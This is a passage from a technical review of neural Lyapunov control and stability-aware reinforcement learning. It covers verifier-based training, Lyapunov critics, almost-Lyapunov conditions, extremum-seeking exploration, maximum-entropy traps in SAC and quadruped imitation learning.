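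Wei and colleagues report that training did not converge in a reasonable time on any system with four or more variables. This does not settle whether the learner or dReal caused the problem. The pendulum failures are easier to diagnose because Lu and colleagues' runs without shaping averaged only 143 seconds, including failures, so dReal was not stuck for hours. They describe training that settles on a V with a violation that extends beyond the excluded ball and cannot shrink it further.

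An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that the difficulty lies in the learner. They left out their first stage and trained only on counterexamples, which they found by gradient search rather than with dReal. On the cart-pole and the 2D quadrotor, this never produced a controller that passed even the simulation test, so a faster solver would not have helped. When they used only the first stage, the controllers always passed in simulation, but gradient search always found violations. Counterexamples therefore seem to work well for repairing a nearly correct pair but badly for finding one.

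Later methods have kept the counterexamples but changed other parts of the method. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses them to train controllers for machines whose properties vary, such as a pendulum whose motor changes in effectiveness. Wei and colleagues still start from an LQR controller, but they train on a fixed set of samples with safety margins and look for violations only in the final check.

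Ledesma Martin and Pauli's November 2026 method keeps the most of the original method, including the LQR start, the Lyapunov risk and the loop between learner and verifier. The main change is to the Lyapunov function V, which they write as ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that cannot shrink or stretch distances by more than fixed factors. This makes V positive away from the target without training or checking, and keeps the level sets fairly round. On the pendulum, every run passed verification at the first attempt, while an ordinary network needed about five attempts on average. The certified region was also more than four times as large.

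Their path-tracking results are less favorable to neural Lyapunov functions. After they extended each proof to the largest region it could cover, a quadratic Lyapunov function paired with a neural controller had an average region size of 55.8, compared with 24.2 for the best neural Lyapunov function.

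## 2021 to 2026: stability and exploration in reinforcement learning

The 2019 method uses a machine's equations to compute the Lie derivative during training and to prove its sign. Chang's later papers don't use the equations. In reinforcement learning, the program applies an action, observes the next state and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for that step. It has to find a good policy from this experience alone.

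The policy usually defines a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each state, and the program draws an action at random from it. An action's Q-value in a given state is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy, with later rewards counting for less. Its advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value in that state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes actions with a positive advantage more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns Q-values from stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping the actions random.

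### Lyapunov critics

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, estimate the Lie derivative from two consecutive states. (Chang is the first of the two authors.) If the machine moves from s to s′ in time Δt, the estimate is

V̇ ≈ (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt.

They put this estimate into the Lyapunov risk from 2019 and train a network V on recorded motions. V then serves as a Lyapunov critic, which steers the training of the policy by changing the advantage A of each action to

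(1 − β)A + β min(0, −V̇),

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.5, an action has an advantage of 1, and V rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in 0.05 seconds. V̇ is then 0.6 and the new advantage is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If V had fallen, the new advantage would have been 0.5 however fast the fall. PPO uses these values in place of the usual ones.

The reward is not used to train V, because a system's stability does not depend on how its behavior is scored. This is the main difference from the closest earlier method, the Lyapunov-based actor-critic (LAC) of Minghao Han and colleagues, which builds V from a cost that reflects only stabilization. One drawback is that V needs retraining after every policy update, because each update changes the controlled system. Chang and Gao acknowledge that their method is not very sample-efficient.

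### Almost Lyapunov conditions

A V learned this way will usually rise at some states. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, proved that small violations still allow a weaker form of stability. Let D be the set of states where V lies between two positive levels c₁ < c₂, and choose a rate a > 0. Let Ω be the part of D where V̇ ≥ −aV, so that V falls too slowly or rises. Apart from smoothness assumptions, the theorem has three conditions:

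- the system never stands still in D;
- the largest value of V̇ in D is below ac₁;
- each connected piece of Ω has a volume of at most ε, which must be below a limit that depends on the system.

If a motion starts with V slightly below c₂, then V never exceeds c₂. Within a bounded time, V drops to slightly above c₁ and stays at or below that level. With n state variables, the margins below c₂ and above c₁ are both hε^(1/n) + gε, where h and g are constants, so they vanish as the violations shrink.

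The proof uses the fact that V̇ cannot jump between neighboring states. If V rises at some state, then V falls too slowly or rises throughout a ball of some minimum radius around it. As the system moves, a disc of that radius sweeps out a tube inside the same piece of Ω. Because the system has a minimum speed, the tube soon becomes too large for a small piece to contain, so the system must leave. If it could stand still inside a piece, it might stay there forever, however small the piece. V̇ has to climb from a clearly negative value before V can rise, and it has to return there afterwards, so V falls on balance over a short enough passage.

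In Liu and colleagues' example, the state spirals toward the origin except in a disc of radius 0.01, where it is pushed slightly outward near the disc's center. D is a ring with radii 0.7 and 1, and the disc covers about one five-thousandth of it. "Almost" is a strict requirement, because with the constants they chose, their formulas allow a violating area of at most about 0.0004, and the disc already takes up 0.0003.

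Chang and Gao's printed version omits the condition that the system never stands still. It also appears to swap two sets, requiring V to fall fast enough on the part of Ω outside D, where there are no states, instead of on the part of D outside Ω.

To check the conditions, Chang and Gao divide the state space into cells and estimate V̇ at the center of each. This is much weaker evidence than a dReal proof. The cell size must come from a bound on how sharply V̇ can vary, and the limit on ε depends on the machine's minimum speed, among other things. Without the system's equations, a learner can only estimate these quantities. Chang and Gao say they cannot expect to certify true Lyapunov functions from samples, and their paper does not report the cell sizes or constants used in their checks. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, even ten cells per axis would make a trillion cells.

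### Results, and a later test by other researchers

On the inverted pendulum, Chang and Gao found a level set of their critic with only a few violations of the conditions, all near the center. For a policy trained with plain PPO, they could not find a region that met the conditions. The quadratic function from LQR also failed, even with the controller from their own method, so what they could show about that controller depended on the learned V. LAC's function had violations near the target but met the conditions farther out. In simulation, the new method and LAC both brought the rod upright without letting it fall, while the PPO and SAC policies sometimes let it swing down first.

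On the 12-variable quadrotor, the new method learned to follow a horizontal path, while LAC failed to learn a working controller. In the driving task, every method followed the training path, but Chang and Gao's controller did better on an unseen path. They attribute this to its region of attraction, though they show only one unseen path.

Walker and Hopper are simulated legged robots that earn reward for moving forward fast. LAC does not apply to these tasks because its cost must describe stabilization. Chang and Gao trained their critic only to keep the joints near an upright posture and did not change the reward. Their method typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC, and they judged its posture and gait to be better.

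In *MSACL* (2025), Yongwei Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested the 2021 method against their own. (The Zhang of Chang's later papers is Ruipeng Zhang.) They name the 2021 method as an inspiration but consider its need for fresh data prohibitive on physical machines. MSACL can reuse old data because it is built on SAC, to which it adds a Lyapunov critic. It also uses stretches of about 20 steps instead of single steps, and trains V to shrink by at least 15 percent per step, which should leave less than 5 percent of V after 19 steps.

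They trained each method five times per task, kept the best policy and ran it from 100 starting states. The table gives the percentage of runs that came within 0.01 of the target.

| Task | PPO | 2021 method | LAC | MSACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 69 | 78 | 98 |
| Ducted fan | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-link robot | 48 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
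| Car tracking | 85 | 90 | 17 | 99 |
| Quadrotor tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Since the 2021 method is PPO with a Lyapunov critic, the first two columns give a rough measure of what the critic adds. It never lowers performance and improves it greatly on the pendulum. On the quadrotor, LAC always came within 0.2 of the target and the 2021 method never did, the reverse of what Chang and Gao found. This doesn't refute their result, because the new task uses a helical path and a rival team ran the comparison, but it suggests that the earlier success depended on the setup. MSACL's own V also comes from samples, so its perfect score doesn't prove stability either.

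### Learning from an expert's motions

Chang is third of four authors on *Learning Stabilization Control from Observations by Learning Lyapunov-like Proxy Models* (2023), which removes the reward as well. Ganai, Hirayama and colleagues start from recordings of an expert's states, without the expert's actions. They note that hand-written rewards can lead to unintended behavior, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

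They first train V on the recordings with the loss

V(0)² + max(0, −V(s)) + β₁(c + V̇)²,

where β₁ and c are positive constants. The last term differs from the 2019 loss, which only requires V to fall. Here V should fall at the constant rate c, so V(s) is roughly c times the time that the expert still needs from s. (This cannot hold at the target itself, where nothing moves.) A steeper V could push a car to speeds at which it cannot stabilize, while a flatter one could make the learner too cautious.

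In the second step, PPO trains a policy with a reward that is high where V is low and a penalty whenever V rises. In simulation, the learner reached at least 85 percent of the expert's performance on every task, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. The rival method, GAIfO, trains a second network to distinguish the learner's motions from the expert's. GAIfO did little better than a random policy on two of the harder tasks, balancing Hopper and swinging up a two-link arm.

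Ganai and colleagues also trained policies in a simulator and ran them on a small robot car at a target speed of 0.3 meters per second. Their policy tracked two paths better than GAIfO and two other versions of their method, one with a fixed quadratic V and one with the 2019 loss. The comparison with the 2019 loss supports the constant-rate term, but the evidence is plotted paths without error figures.

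### Better exploratory actions

Random actions are a poor way to explore when a machine is unstable. A quadrotor needs balanced thrust from its four propellers, and independent random changes soon tip it over. In *Extremum-Seeking Action Selection for Accelerating Policy Optimization* (2024), Chang and Gao improve each random action before the machine carries it out.

They borrow extremum seeking, a control technique that finds a function's peak without needing its formula. For example, J(u) = −(u − 3)² peaks at u = 3. Varying u around 1 by 0.2 sin ωt gives the response −4 + 0.8 sin ωt − 0.04 sin² ωt. Multiplied by sin ωt, this response averages +0.4 over a cycle, so u should increase. Around u = 4 the average is −0.2, so u should decrease, and at the peak the average is zero. A high-pass filter removes the constant −4, which doesn't indicate direction.

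In the reinforcement learning version, the Q-value takes the place of J. The policy proposes an action a_t, and the program keeps a running correction v(t), which starts each episode at zero. It updates the correction by

v(t+1) = v(t) + α sin(ωt) H[Q(s, a_t + v(t) + K sin ωt)],

where H is the high-pass filter, K the size of the sine wave and α the step size. The machine receives a_t + v(t). The sine wave itself goes only to the network that estimates Q. Standard extremum seeking also has a low-pass filter, which Chang and Gao drop because some remaining wobble helps exploration. They prefer this procedure to following the network's gradient, since the learned Q-values are so jagged that the gradient often misleads.

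PPO assumes that actions come from the current policy, but the shifted actions do not, and the paper describes no correction for this.

Chang and Gao added the method to PPO and SAC and tested it on the pendulum, Hopper, Walker and a detailed quadrotor simulator, with five random seeds each. The method sped up learning in all four environments and outperformed a common alternative, adding noise to the policy's parameters. After equal training, PPO with the method followed a figure-eight path with the quadrotor, while plain PPO lost control. Each episode took at most 50 percent longer to run, so the method reduces computing time by less than it reduces the experience needed.

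They varied the settings only on the pendulum. K = 0.2 worked best. Learning was slower at 0.1, and larger values sped up early learning but made results vary more between seeds. Frequencies above 10π radians per second were less effective, possibly because even 10π gives only four samples per cycle if the simulator used its usual steps of 0.05 seconds. The corrections should fade as training proceeds, because a nearly optimal policy is sensitive to disturbance.

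### When randomness misleads

SAC's bonus for randomness is also meant to help exploration. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that it can make the wrong policy optimal. Chang is second of the three authors. SAC maximizes the total of reward plus α times entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its actions. (This α is a weight, not the step size above.)

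In their constructed example, actions from −1 up to 0 lead to a good state and actions from 0 to 1 lead to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then keep actions between −0.1 and 0.1.

With α = 1, however, SAC assigns the bad state a higher value. A policy there can spread over an interval of length 2, which has entropy ln 2 = 0.69, for a total of −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. In the good state, the policy must stay within an interval of length 0.2, which has entropy ln 0.2 = −1.61, for a total of 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. Discounted by 0.99, these totals are −0.304 and −0.603. In their test, SAC settled on the bad state and PPO on the good one.

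More training would not help, because SAC has found the optimum of its own objective. With these rewards, lowering α below about 0.87 would reverse SAC's preference. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any positive α, some reward for the bad state recreates the trap. They also show how to add states to any task so that the entropy-seeking policy becomes as bad as the worst possible one, while the truly optimal policy keeps its value. These results prove that traps can exist but do not show that ordinary control tasks contain them.

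Their experiments address that second question. SAC did worse than PPO on a fast vehicle, a simulated four-legged robot and a quadrotor with four separately controlled rotors. It did better on a two-link arm, Hopper and a task where PPO got stuck in front of a wall. PPO and SAC differ in many ways besides entropy, so these results alone do not show what caused the gaps in performance.

Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a second Q-network on SAC's own data without the entropy term. At a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's values favored steering farther away, while the second network's values favored braking and steering back, as PPO did. When they changed SAC to use the second network's values wherever the two sets differed strongly, the average score rose from −475 to −248 on the quadrotor and from −2,004 to −1,250 on the vehicle, though the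 vehicle gain is uncertain because those scores varied so much. On Hopper, the score fell slightly, from 3,484 to 3,285. They do not offer this as a practical algorithm, because comparing the values properly is unrealistic with many action variables.

MSACL keeps SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, yet it reached the target in every quadrotor run. SAC and PPO both failed on that task. The bonus may therefore do less harm when a Lyapunov critic also guides the policy.

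Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results may bear on adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback, but do not develop the idea.

### Walking from a few seconds of data

A walking robot's equations of motion change at every footfall, which is especially hard to handle when the robot has four legs. Four feet can touch the ground in 16 combinations at each moment, so ten moments allow about a trillion sequences. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a controller to imitate a robot that already walks.

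Imitation is usually done by behavior cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the expert's action at each recorded state. The network can match every recorded action and still respond wrongly when the robot strays slightly from those states. Zhang and colleagues argue that near a steady gait, the best correction is approximately a linear function of the deviation, as in LQR. To handle the jumps in state at contact, they consider the state once per cycle, for instance whenever a particular foot lands. For small deviations, the deviation at each landing is approximately a fixed matrix times the deviation at the previous one. If all the matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude below one, these deviations die out and the gait is stable.

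They conclude that the amount of data needed depends on the size of this linear rule, not the size of the network. Walking also revisits the same critical states every cycle. The argument is only partly convincing, because their bound assumes that the recorded states spread in every direction around the gait, and a very steady expert would provide little spread.

Their method, latent variation regularization, never computes the linear rule. It takes pairs of similar recorded states and compares the change in the expert's action with the change in the network's last hidden layer. If two small deviations called for similar corrections, they should also shift the hidden layer in similar directions. The training loss is

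L = L_BC + 0.1 L_KL,

where L_BC is the behavior-cloning error and L_KL measures the mismatch between the two patterns of directions.

In simulation, the method matched the expert with one recorded trajectory or less, while behavior cloning needed far more data. Both fitted the recorded actions about equally well, so they differed in how they handled states outside the recordings. When trained on flat ground, its policies also kept walking on rough terrain where behavior cloning failed.

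They ran the physical tests on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Each task had at most two five-second recordings, or 500 data points in all. The robot learned to walk sideways, backward, and forward at up to 1 meter per second, and they also tested it on bricks and grass. A robot trained by behavior cloning on the same data failed to walk. The "seconds of demonstration" don't include the training of the expert, which was itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

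The paper does not report the number of physical trials or falls. It also does not report the eigenvalues for any trained policy, so the evidence for a stable gait is that the robot kept walking in the tests.
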